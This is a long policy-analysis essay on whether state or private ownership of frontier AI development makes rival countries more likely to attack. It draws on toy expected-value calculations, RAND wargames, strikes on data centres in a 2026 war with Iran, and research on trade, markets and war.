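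Giving each state a full copy of the model would come closer to the 1946 plan, since neither could gain a monopoly by seizing what was on its own soil. The states would still be unequal if one had many more chips, because computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how quickly it can train a better one. Each extra copy would also be another target for theft.

MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had built AGI. He would encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine to agree. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. These resemble the separate padlocks on Schelling's shared vault. Belfield's plan has no comparable safeguards. American security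 agencies would guard all the computing clusters on American soil, so to seize them the United States would have to do little more than cut off its allies.

A model normally has to be unlocked to run, so the padlocks would not stop a host from seizing it while it was in use. The other members would have to switch it off in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unnecessary shutdown would do the others 10 units of harm and letting the host keep the model would do them 100. By the rule in the first-strike model, they should switch it off as soon as they think the chance of seizure is above 10 per cent. Making shutdowns less disruptive and easier to reverse would lower that threshold, so false alarms would be less harmful but more common. A host that relied on the model to defend its networks would know that the others might switch it off on suspicion, which would give it a reason to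 seize the data centre first. Members could reduce this danger by keeping the shared model out of their military systems, so that nobody's defences depended on it.

MacAskill's safeguards would also protect only the founders. China could buy shares, but it would have no data centre, no part of the encrypted weights and no kill switch. If Washington took over the American half of the project, Britain and Japan could shut it down, while China could only protest. The consultants of 1946 wanted to put plants in other countries because they thought nothing else would make those countries feel secure. To give China the same security, the founders would have to put some of the project's best data centres in China and let Beijing switch off the ones in America.

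## Whether a rival would find a state programme more threatening

A country with no share in its rival's AI has to judge the danger from outside. On one view, it would care little about who formally owns the system, because the danger in a confrontation depends on who could use it. If a model can disable air defences and the rival government can get hold of it, the generals who rely on those defences have no reason to care whether the model belongs to a ministry or a private company.

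Some analysts do expect the owner to matter. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high if the American government runs a national AI project and medium if it leaves development to lightly regulated companies. They list "less international provocation" among the advantages of light regulation. The ratings are their own judgement, and the national project they have in mind is a race for unilateral control over global AI development, so a rival might object to that aim rather than to state ownership. Barnett and Scher also doubt that light regulation would last, because they expect governments to step in once AI becomes strategically important. A rival that expects the same may not find private ownership very reassuring.

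### How each country reads the other

Analyst Paul Triolo argues in his essay on nationalization in The Cairo Review that authority over frontier AI has become more important than ownership. He thinks the biggest danger is that each country treats the other's soft nationalization as proof of militarization.

According to Triolo, Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic and the presence of the company's engineers inside the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values or safety commitments get in its way once AI becomes strategically vital. He thinks other events strengthen this impression, such as a former NSA director joining OpenAI's board and executives comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons. An executive may intend that comparison as an argument for regulation, but officials in Beijing may hear it as a statement of American intentions if they already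 assume that the companies and the government work closely together. Triolo also expects them to see the June 2026 export order as further evidence of this closeness, and not mainly as a dispute about safety.

He writes that American analysts often make the same mistake in reverse by treating Chinese laboratories as "already nationalized in all but name". He considers both readings incomplete because each government is still working out how to handle a technology that is both a commercial product and a military tool.

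Triolo doesn't name the Chinese analysts he has in mind, so it is hard to judge how widespread or influential their view is. Other accounts of Chinese thinking are more mixed. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would want to spy on American projects and leave them running. These are all Western accounts, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis.

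Some evidence also suggests that official sponsorship gets a rival's attention. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* from SCSP, an American think tank, describes two Chinese research institutes as "national programs" that openly aim to achieve AGI. It treats such programmes as a sign of which government is better organised to benefit, and points out that the United States had no named equivalent. A Chinese analyst using the same test would presumably be more worried by an American Manhattan Project for AI than by a few companies with similar computers.

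### When a preventive attack would pay

A simple calculation shows when ownership would change a rival's decision. The figures are invented. The rival attacks the project if

s × q × L > C,

where s is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss the rival fears, and C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The remaining term, q, is the chance that the rival would suffer the loss if it did nothing. For that to happen, the project must succeed (a chance of 0.6), the state must control the result, and the state must use it to coerce the rival (0.7).

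Let L be 100, C be 20 and s be 0.6. If the government runs the project, the rival might put the chance of state control at 0.95. Then q is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.399, and attacking averts an expected loss of 23.9, which is more than C, so the rival attacks. If a company runs the project and the rival thinks the company has an even chance of staying independent, attacking averts an expected loss of 12.6, and the rival waits. But if the rival is 90 per cent sure that the government would seize the company's work, attacking averts an expected loss of 22.7, and the rival attacks.

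| Project | Chance of state control | Loss averted if s = 0.6 | Loss averted if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State programme | 0.95 | 23.9 | 12.0 |
| Company the rival expects the state to seize | 0.9 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| Company with an even chance of staying independent | 0.5 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

With s at 0.6, the rival attacks whenever it puts the chance of state control above about 79 per cent. Private ownership therefore protects a project only if the rival believes the project would stay private in a crisis. An American company that takes its government to court might persuade Beijing of that. A Chinese company would have more trouble persuading Washington, where many analysts already assume that the Communist Party is in charge.

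In the last column, the developer spreads its work over more sites and halves the chance that sabotage succeeds. The rival then does better to wait in every case. In this example dispersal does more for peace than private ownership does, and a government could disperse its own laboratories too.

Ownership also makes no difference if the rival's fears are very small or very large. With s at 0.6 and the other figures unchanged, the rival leaves even a state programme alone if L is below about 84. If L is above about 159, it attacks even a company with a 50% chance of staying independent. Ownership changes the rival's decision only when L is between those figures.

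RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* uses similar variables, according to *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2025). The paper considers the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the first country to build it to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that has fallen behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

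A company could even look more dangerous than a state programme if it were better at research. Suppose the rival gives the company a 75 per cent chance of success and the government's own laboratory 60 per cent, and is still 90 per cent sure that the state would seize the company's work. Attacking the company then averts a loss of 28.4, against 23.9 for attacking the state programme. Supporters of private development therefore cannot easily claim both that companies will keep America ahead and that their success will alarm China less, unless they can also show that the government could not use the companies' work.

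The calculation leaves out the fear that the developers might lose control of their AI, which would make an attack more attractive whether the project was private or state-run.

#### Open attack and covert sabotage

How much an attacker would lose depends heavily on the method of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious level of progress at which to start one. For an open attack, s would be low and C perhaps far above 20, so a rational government would not openly attack either a state or a private project.

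Covert sabotage might cost very little. If C is 5, the rival attacks in all six cases in the table, including those where the developer has spread its work over more sites. Mueller similarly argues that, in general, making an attack less likely to succeed does little to deter it if the attacker loses little by trying. He adds that an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation. But attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage, so the attacker gains less.

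Ownership is therefore most likely to matter for attacks of moderate cost, such as a large cyberattack that the victim could probably trace. It might also affect C itself, because an attack on a government site could provoke a stronger response than an attack on a company. Mueller thinks companies may resist paying for extra sites and tighter security unless they are convinced these are necessary. A government could order the work in its own laboratories or require companies by law to do it.

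The leading state may also be tempted to attack its rivals. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A rival therefore has to consider whether the leader would attack it after developing AGI. A company with a monopoly would have a commercial reason to want competitors held back, but it would need its government to start a war.

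*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that nobody can control. Because the players are countries, the model does not show whether private ownership would change the result.

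### What players chose in RAND's exercises

RAND has run exercises in which people have to make such decisions under pressure. Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. According to a companion RAND report, players act as senior officials on the committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support.

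Players had to decide whether to believe these claims, and wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether getting AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation for American companies, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. How seriously players took options that might destabilise a crisis depended on how large and lasting they thought the first-mover advantage would be.

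This fits the calculation, in which a larger feared loss makes attack more attractive. But the exercises can't show whether state ownership made the Chinese programme more frightening, because the players never faced a private Chinese company with the same money and deadline. The players also all took American roles. RAND's summary doesn't include how many players took each position.

Girven, who works on the exercises, says they have involved policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The series has included 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A two-hour discussion can show which arguments appeal to such people, but officials facing a real decision would have more time, better intelligence and a much stronger fear of being wrong. The scenario still suggests that its designers considered a large, state-backed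 Chinese programme a believable reason for alarm in Washington.

### What states have actually attacked

Governments have sometimes used force to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The American government considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Mueller notes that nearly all the methods states might use against AI, including missile strikes, sabotage and assassination, have been tried or considered against nuclear or conventional weapons programmes.

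All of these nuclear programmes belonged to states, so they offer no comparison with private ones. They show that a declared civilian purpose gives limited protection. Iraq said its reactor was for research and accepted international inspections, and Iran said its enrichment was peaceful, but the attackers judged both by what they might produce. None of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can, so these attacks are a poor guide to how either would treat the other's AI projects.

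#### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

On March 1, 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage to all three. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

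Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence work. Several news organisations reported that it used Claude to help identify targets during its attacks on Iran. Nobody outside the companies and the military knows whether any of that work ran in the damaged buildings.

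*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose, but highly unlikely that it knew whether they served the American or Israeli military. Cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where each one's data is stored, and they can move work between countries. Private ownership may have made the sites more attractive targets, because damaging them frightened investors in the Gulf and hurt companies that drive the American stock market.

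Iran soon threatened more private companies. On March 31 its Revolutionary Guards named 18 American firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, as "legitimate targets", according to The Next Web's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026). Three days later one of their generals published a video with satellite pictures that threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. He said Iran would strike if Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iran's power and desalination plants, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. The general was using the threat to the AI campus to deter American strikes, in a dispute that had nothing to do with who would reach AGI first.

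Attackers hit Iranian computing facilities as well. In March a strike damaged a data centre of Bank Sepah, a state-run bank that pays much of the Iranian military, according to The Jerusalem Post. On April 6 another strike hit Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) says that the university's data centre supported Iran's AI platform and that Iranian state media blamed Israel and the United States for the strike. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside universities. A Sharif professor called the university "a purely academic institution", according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

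Neither private nor public ownership kept these data centres safe. RUSI explains that the law gives a commercial data centre more protection than a military one if it does only civilian work. If it also works for the military, an enemy may sometimes attack it lawfully, provided that the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker often can't tell whether a data centre does military work. Companies could make their civilian data centres safer by doing military work at visibly separate sites, but this would also show an enemy where to find that work.

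The strikes are weaker evidence about preventive attack. The countries were already at war, so one more strike was a much smaller escalation than China bombing Virginia in peacetime would be. None of the published explanations describes Iran's strikes as an attempt to stop the United States from building better AI. The strikes are closer to what might happen in a war over Taiwan, where Mueller thinks either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or gain leverage, whatever had started the war.

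### Models that never leave the company

A company may withhold a model it considers too dangerous for the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Cairo Review argues that such a company has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too important to sell like ordinary products. A rival could reason the same way and assume that the government will want the model. It would also have less evidence of how good the model was.

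A rival can test a public model to learn the minimum its developer can do. As companies keep more of their best work internal, this minimum becomes a poorer guide to what they can actually do. The rival can still watch data centres go up and estimate how many chips and how much electricity they use. But it can't tell from a satellite picture whether a company is training a customer-service model or using an unreleased model to design its successor. It also can't see whether the company has quietly given that unreleased model to its government.

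Spies could fill some of these gaps, but Chinese leaders would not learn from a stolen test result what American officials intended to do with the model. Barnett and Scher warn that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only if each side can see much of the other's work.

A vague report about a company's model can make a rival more willing to attack. Suppose the rival in the earlier calculation reads that a company has an astonishing unreleased model, and raises its estimate of the project's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. With s still at 0.6, it now attacks if it puts the chance of state control above 53 per cent, down from 79 per cent. The threshold falls even though the company's ownership has not changed, and it would fall even if the report were false.

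From outside, secrecy for safety looks much the same as secrecy for military advantage. A company that holds back its strongest model may be acting responsibly, but it gives up much of the openness that was supposed to make private development less alarming. A state laboratory would probably be more secretive still, since people in a classified programme might go to prison for talking to reporters, while a private company's employees may lose their jobs. Leaks give a rival some warning, but without test results it has to guess how worried to be.

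### The moment of takeover

Moving from private to state control could be more dangerous than either arrangement. If a rival expects Washington to seize a laboratory only in a crisis or after a breakthrough, as Triolo does, it will take nationalization as evidence of one or the other.

For example, suppose the rival starts with a 10 per cent belief that an American company has made a breakthrough. It thinks Washington would take over the company with a probability of 60 per cent if there had been one and 5 per cent if there had not. When the takeover comes, the rival's belief in a breakthrough should rise to

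(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57 per cent.

If Washington often took over companies for other reasons, and had a 30 per cent chance of doing so even without a breakthrough, the same takeover would raise the rival's belief in a breakthrough to only 18 per cent. Nationalization is much more alarming to a rival when the government reserves it for emergencies.

Mueller suggested that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to use AGI built by a private laboratory. Seizing the laboratory would largely remove that doubt. At the same time, the government would start moving researchers and computers behind better defences. The rival would then fear the project more and have less time to attack it.

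The preventive-attack calculation shows how these changes combine. The rival would lose 20 by attacking. Before the takeover, it thinks the company is as likely to be independent as state-controlled, so an attack would avert a loss of only 12.6. The takeover raises its estimate of the chance of state control to 0.95, and suspicion of a breakthrough raises its estimate of the chance of success to 0.8, so an attack would now avert a loss of 31.9. Six months later, once the government has dispersed the project and halved the chance that sabotage works, an attack would avert a loss of only 16. The rival would therefore want to attack after the takeover but before the dispersal, even though it would be willing to wait at either other time.

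If the government protected the companies' sites before taking control, there would be no such gap. The chance that sabotage works would already be 0.3 on the day of the takeover, and attacking would avert a loss of 16 from the start. A rival might still guess that the new security was preparation for a takeover. But companies have ordinary reasons to protect their equipment, especially since the Iranian strikes, so extra security would be less alarming than a sudden seizure.

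Taking control in small steps might also help, because no single step would reveal much. The United States has already taken some of these steps, and a rival that now considers seizure 90 per cent likely would learn little about control from a formal takeover, though it could still learn a lot about timing. It would ask why Washington had acted that week, and a government that had kept the reason secret might struggle to give a convincing answer.

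In Two Moonshots, the company makes the first approach to the government. Some of the support that players favoured, such as money and access to classified data, would look to Beijing like the start of a state programme, even if officials intended to leave the company independent. The players were also responding to news of a Chinese programme. Each government could take the other's reaction as proof that its own was justified.

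A takeover in China would be harder to see, because Beijing would probably take control through rules and instructions long before it changed a company's legal owner. American officials could miss it if they waited for formal nationalisation, but if they looked for earlier signs, they might mistake an ordinary inspection for military mobilisation.

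## Whether commerce restrains states in a crisis

The claim that companies with foreign customers would discourage a war belongs to the commercial peace, a family of theories that trade, investment or private property makes war less likely. Political scientists have tested these theories for decades against records of military disputes, but nobody has tested them on frontier AI, so applying them there is an inference.

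Commerce could restrain a government in three ways. A war destroys profitable trade, which makes fighting more expensive. Open financial markets let a leader show resolve by accepting financial losses instead of using force. A government that owns little property must raise its money from taxpayers, who may not want to pay for a war. Only the third depends directly on how much the state owns.

### Trade that a war would destroy

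Lost trade fits easily into the first-strike model. Suppose war would destroy trade worth T to a country, whoever struck first. Striking now costs F + T and being struck costs S + T, so striking first is the cheaper choice only when

p > (F + T)/(S + T).

With F = 30 and S = 100, as before, trade worth 20 raises the threshold from 0.3 to 50/120, or about 0.42, so leaders who put the chance of an enemy attack at 40 per cent now wait.

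Trade also makes it easier to find a settlement. In the earlier dispute over something worth 100, each side would accept anything above 30. If war also cost each side 10 in lost trade, each would accept anything above 20. But if only one side had trade to lose, its rival could push it down to 20 without giving up anything in return. A country that depends on trade with its rival has more reason to avoid war, which may tempt the rival to threaten one.

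The best-known evidence for this mechanism comes from John Oneal and Bruce Russett's *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), which studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985. They recorded whether each pair had a militarised dispute in each year, counting threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They divided each pair's trade by the size of each country's economy and used the lower figure, because the less dependent country is freer to start a dispute. Pairs that traded more had fewer disputes, even after they allowed for other differences such as distance and military strength. In a later book with data going back to the 1880s, Oneal and Russett estimated that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations together lowered the risk of a dispute by roughly 70 per cent.

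Some of this association could arise because companies avoid investing in trade that they expect a war to interrupt. Katherine Barbieri found the opposite in data from 1870 to 1938, when countries with close trade ties had more disputes. Schneider (2013) reports the objection that her analysis omitted the countries' power. Powerful countries trade a great deal and also get into many disputes, so a study that ignores power can make trade appear to cause disputes.

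Barbieri also measured a country's trade with a partner as a share of its total trade, whereas Oneal and Russett measured it relative to the size of the country's economy. A poor, closed country might do half its foreign trade with a neighbour and still lose almost nothing if that trade stopped. Barbieri's measure would count the two as closely connected, but Oneal and Russett's would not. Their measure is closer to T, the amount a war would put at risk.

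Using data from 1950 to 2000, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded heavily with each other, but more likely to fight if they were very open to trade with other countries. A country with many trading partners can more easily replace any one of them. An AI company that sells in many countries but not in China may therefore do little to discourage war with China.

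#### Why trade did not prevent war in 1914

Since Lenin, critics have cited the First World War as evidence against the idea that commerce prevents war. Trade had grown for decades, and Britain was Germany's largest export market. Patrick McDonald, in *The Invisible Hand of Peace* (2009), answers that this growth happened despite extensive government constraints on private business. He thinks the amount of trade matters less than whether private owners and competitive markets direct it. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu instead pointed out in 2012 that the most closely connected powers had settled a series of earlier crises peacefully, and that the July crisis began in eastern Europe, where economic ties were weaker.

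The second answer is more relevant to a war over Taiwan. Trade between two great powers may discourage them from attacking each other directly but fail to stop a war that begins elsewhere and draws them in. *The Invisible Hand of Peace* acknowledges that the Taiwan Strait has been a hard case for the theory. Trade, travel and investment between China and Taiwan grew quickly from the end of the 1980s. Yet in 1995 China responded to the Taiwanese president's visit to an American university by test-firing missiles around the island, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups.

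#### Expected trade

Political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect than about their current trade. Dependence on a supplier encourages peace if they expect to keep buying what they need, but war if they expect to be cut off. In 1941 Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, but the oil stopped after Washington froze Japanese assets that July. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and soon seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

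In the first-strike model, T deters an attack only if leaders expect trade to continue in peacetime. If they expect to lose the trade anyway, war would cause no further loss of trade, and the threshold drops from 0.42 back to 0.3. If attacking would also win them resources worth 15, as Japan hoped, the net loss from striking is only 15 and the threshold falls to 0.15.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that this kind of theory does not explain how leaders' expectations follow from objective features of the international system. The objection is serious, because a historian who knows that a war broke out can nearly always find a leader who was pessimistic about trade beforehand. The problem is smaller when a government has announced what it will stop selling, as the United States has with its chip controls.

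### What still joins American and Chinese AI

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has changed the rules repeatedly since. Trade can grow while becoming less important to a company, as it did for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier AI. Its revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong rose from about $7 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about $17 billion three years later. Its revenue elsewhere grew faster, so those customers' share of the total fell from about a quarter to 13 per cent. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95 per cent to zero.

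In August 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20, if the US government received 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. Either government could end sales on these terms at short notice, so by Copeland's reasoning such trade should do less for peace than its dollar value suggests.

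Investment and access to models have also narrowed. Since January 2025, American rules have banned some investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its programming interface in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they were based. The American export order of June 2026 also covered friendly countries, which would have given customers there reason to doubt their future access.

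The American and Chinese AI industries still have some connections. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. American laboratories would lose colleagues and recruits in a war, though they could also lose them in peacetime through visa rules or suspicion. American companies also use model weights that Chinese developers publish for free. This spreads the benefits of AI but creates little trade that a war could destroy. If war came, the companies could keep running the models they had already downloaded and would lose only future versions.

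The United States and China trade far more in everything else than in AI. They exchanged about $580 billion of goods in 2024. A war would put that trade at risk, along with the supply of Taiwanese chips that both countries need. Both would therefore have trade to lose even if AI sales are low, but AI companies would account for little of that loss.

Chip controls may have reduced what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. If Chinese companies can't buy the best Taiwanese-made chips, destroying the factories that make them would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Taiwan's factories are less tempting to seize than oilfields because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, but an attacker who only wanted to slow a rival down would not need to keep them running.

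#### Which companies would gain and lose

AI companies would lose from a long war that cut off chips, frightened investors or damaged data centres, as the war with Iran did. Their interests are less clear when tension stays short of war. Nvidia loses sales when Washington tightens export controls, and it has argued publicly for permission to sell to China. A model developer with no Chinese customers loses little from the same controls, which may slow its competitors. Military contracts give some developers another reason to welcome tension, as arms makers sometimes have.

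Chinese companies are similarly divided. Model developers want the best chips they can get, while chipmakers such as Huawei benefit when American competitors leave the market. The controls therefore give some companies in both countries a financial interest in seeing them continue.

McDonald (2009), in *Liberal Economic Institutions and Peace in the Twentieth Century*, tests the prediction that governments with free-trade policies enter fewer military disputes than governments that protect their industries. Washington and Beijing have both moved towards protection in AI, which the theory suggests could affect the risk of war. However, the theory concerns whole economies, and a country can restrict one strategic technology while trading freely in most other things.

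### Trade as a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why states have become warier of economic ties. Global networks often concentrate in a few hubs, because users prefer the payment system that others use or the most advanced supplier. A state with legal power over a hub can use it to collect information about others (the "panopticon effect") or deny them access (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, Western governments had Iranian banks removed from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

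Frontier AI has several chokepoints. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Washington can restrict many foreign-made chips because they were produced with American technology. China controls another chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earth metals. It restricted exports of these metals in 2025. That autumn, China and the United States agreed to suspend some of their measures against each other.

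A company that runs its models for customers over the internet is also a hub. It can see much of what customers ask for, and its government may be able to make it hand over that information or cut customers off. Segal adds that technology companies could themselves deny weaker states access to data, computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use their copies or take the copies back.

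Farrell and Newman's argument counts against the idea that private ownership keeps commerce out of a confrontation. A state can use a hub for coercion without owning it, but it needs legal authority over the company and officials who know how to exercise that authority. The US government had both when it restricted Nvidia's sales. A private company's success may even give the state more leverage, since foreign customers may be more willing to depend on a commercial product than on one from a foreign government's laboratory.

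Control of an economic chokepoint can help in a crisis by giving leaders an alternative to military force. The 2025 agreement is a modest example, because each side could hurt the other's industries and both chose to hold back. But a chokepoint loses value as its target finds substitutes, and countries that fear being cut off from American AI are already trying to build their own in the name of "AI sovereignty". A government that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it early, and a target that expects to be cut off has less trade to protect. Both could come to see an economic confrontation as something to win quickly.

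### Markets and resolve

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) puts more weight on financial markets, which can ease Fearon's problem of private information. When a leader makes a threat, investors react by selling shares and moving money abroad, and the leader has to accept the damage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that making a threat the rival believes gains 15 for a leader who would really fight and 5 for a bluffer, and that the market reaction reduces either gain by 8. The serious leader would net 7 and makes the threat, while the bluffer would lose 3 and stays quiet. The rival can therefore believe the threat and offer concessions before anyone fires.

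Gartzke tested his account on pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992. He measured market openness using International Monetary Fund records of government restrictions on moving money across borders. Countries with open markets had fewer disputes, as did richer pairs and pairs whose votes in the United Nations suggested similar interests. Once he included these factors, democracy no longer seemed to make a difference. In a related 2005 study, he reported that economic freedom was about 50 times as effective as democracy at reducing violent conflict, but such a ratio can be very large just because the estimated effect of democracy was close to zero.

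Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found three problems with Gartzke's claim to have explained away the peace between democracies:

- The sample left out observations from certain communist countries and from before 1966.
- The result depended on adding controls for region.
- Gartzke had not properly allowed for the effects of time.

The missing communist countries matter particularly because governments that suppressed markets are the most important test of a theory about markets. Dafoe concludes that the democratic peace remains one of the most robust associations in the study of international relations.

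*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) calculated how strong another factor would have to be to account for the whole effect of democracy on peace. Financial openness was strong enough only in the 1980s, and only with Gartzke's measure of democracy. The data on openness are missing for the whole of the 1950s.

These criticisms make it harder to attribute peace to markets, because countries with open markets are often democracies too, and elections may have produced the peace. Markets may still have some effect, but if elections are the main cause, private AI companies in an authoritarian country would not make its government much more peaceful.

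#### What AI shares could tell a rival

Two rivals can signal resolve through markets even if they do not sell AI to each other. American investors have invested heavily in companies that depend on Taiwanese chips, and those companies' shares would probably fall sharply if Washington threatened war over Taiwan. A president who kept up the threat despite the losses would give Beijing some evidence of resolve. State laboratories have no shares, so a country that nationalised all its AI companies would lose part of this signal, though the rest of its stock market would still react.

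The signal can also show that a leader will tolerate only limited losses. In April 2025, after investors sold off American government bonds, Trump suspended many of his new tariffs for 90 days. He raised tariffs on China at the same time, so Beijing could not safely assume that market trouble would make him back down in every dispute. The dispute involved no military threat, but it suggests how a rival might study a leader's reaction to the markets.

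A threat is convincing only if the leader loses something by making it. If a government buys shares to support prices, or if military orders make AI companies more valuable, the loss in the invented example might fall from 8 to 3. The bluffer would then gain 2 overall and make the same threat as the serious leader, so the rival could not tell which leader it faced. The Chinese government has often used state funds to support share prices, which would make market signals from Beijing harder to read.

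Market reactions also provide more information about resolve than about capability. A falling share price may show that a president is willing to accept losses, but not whether a company has an unreleased model that can disable air defences. Investors also need time to respond, which they have during a two-week blockade but not during a cyberattack that ends before the stock exchange opens.

### Governments that need their taxpayers

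*The Purse Strings of Peace* (McDonald, 2007) comes closest to testing whether public ownership makes war more likely. McDonald examines domestic economies rather than foreign trade. A government that earns money from its own property has what he calls "fiscal autonomy". It can spend without first persuading taxpayers or their representatives, and it can reward the supporters who keep it in power. Its leaders then have less reason to fear losing office over an expensive or unsuccessful war, so they are freer to pursue aggressive policies.

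McDonald measures public property as the share of government revenue that comes from what the state owns, such as the profits of state companies and rent from state land, rather than from taxes. A government that gets 40% of its revenue from a state oil company and railway scores much higher than one that gets 5% from its property. He found that states with more public property were more likely to take part in military conflicts. In *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, he tests this measure on pairs of countries from 1970 to 2001 and also examines how its effect combines with that of democracy.

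The measure counts income from public property but misses some forms of state control. A state AI laboratory that lost money would not raise the score, nor would an order telling a private company which customers it could serve or a contract term giving the army free use of a model. The US government gained much of its power over AI in 2026 by such methods, so McDonald's result is weak evidence about soft nationalization. It is more relevant to plans for the government to own a large part of profitable AI companies.

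A revenue measure may also pick up other influences, such as oil, because many governments with a large income from property are oil producers. Oil may affect war by making territory more valuable or by paying for weapons. An association between property income and war among oil exporters and communist states might not hold for a democracy that bought shares in software companies.

In *American Grand Strategy and the Liberal Peace*, the first chapter of his book, McDonald observes that the peace between democracies appeared only after the First World War and that democracies were *more* warlike than autocracies before then. He uses this against a different theory, but it is another reason for caution here. If the effect of elections could reverse from one period to another, the effect of public property might also change, and his tests of it cover only about three decades.

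#### Russia's railways and other people's money

Russia before the First World War illustrates how public property might contribute to war. The state railways and vodka monopoly brought in about half of the government's ordinary revenue in 1913, before expenses. This income reduced the tsar's need for new taxes at a time when Russia was rearming quickly. Public property could have made war more likely by adding to the German fear of Russian power that Fearon describes, even if the Russian government did not want to attack.

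The need to bargain with taxpayers can also be destabilizing. In *The Domestic Politics of Strategic Retrenchment, Power Shifts, and Preventive War*, Chapman, McDonald and Moser model a government that must negotiate with a domestic opposition for military funds. In their model, tax relief that the government offers to avoid a revolution can undermine the order between states. A country whose voters restrain military spending may feel safe if its rival's voters do the same, but it has reason to worry if the rival government has a large income of its own.

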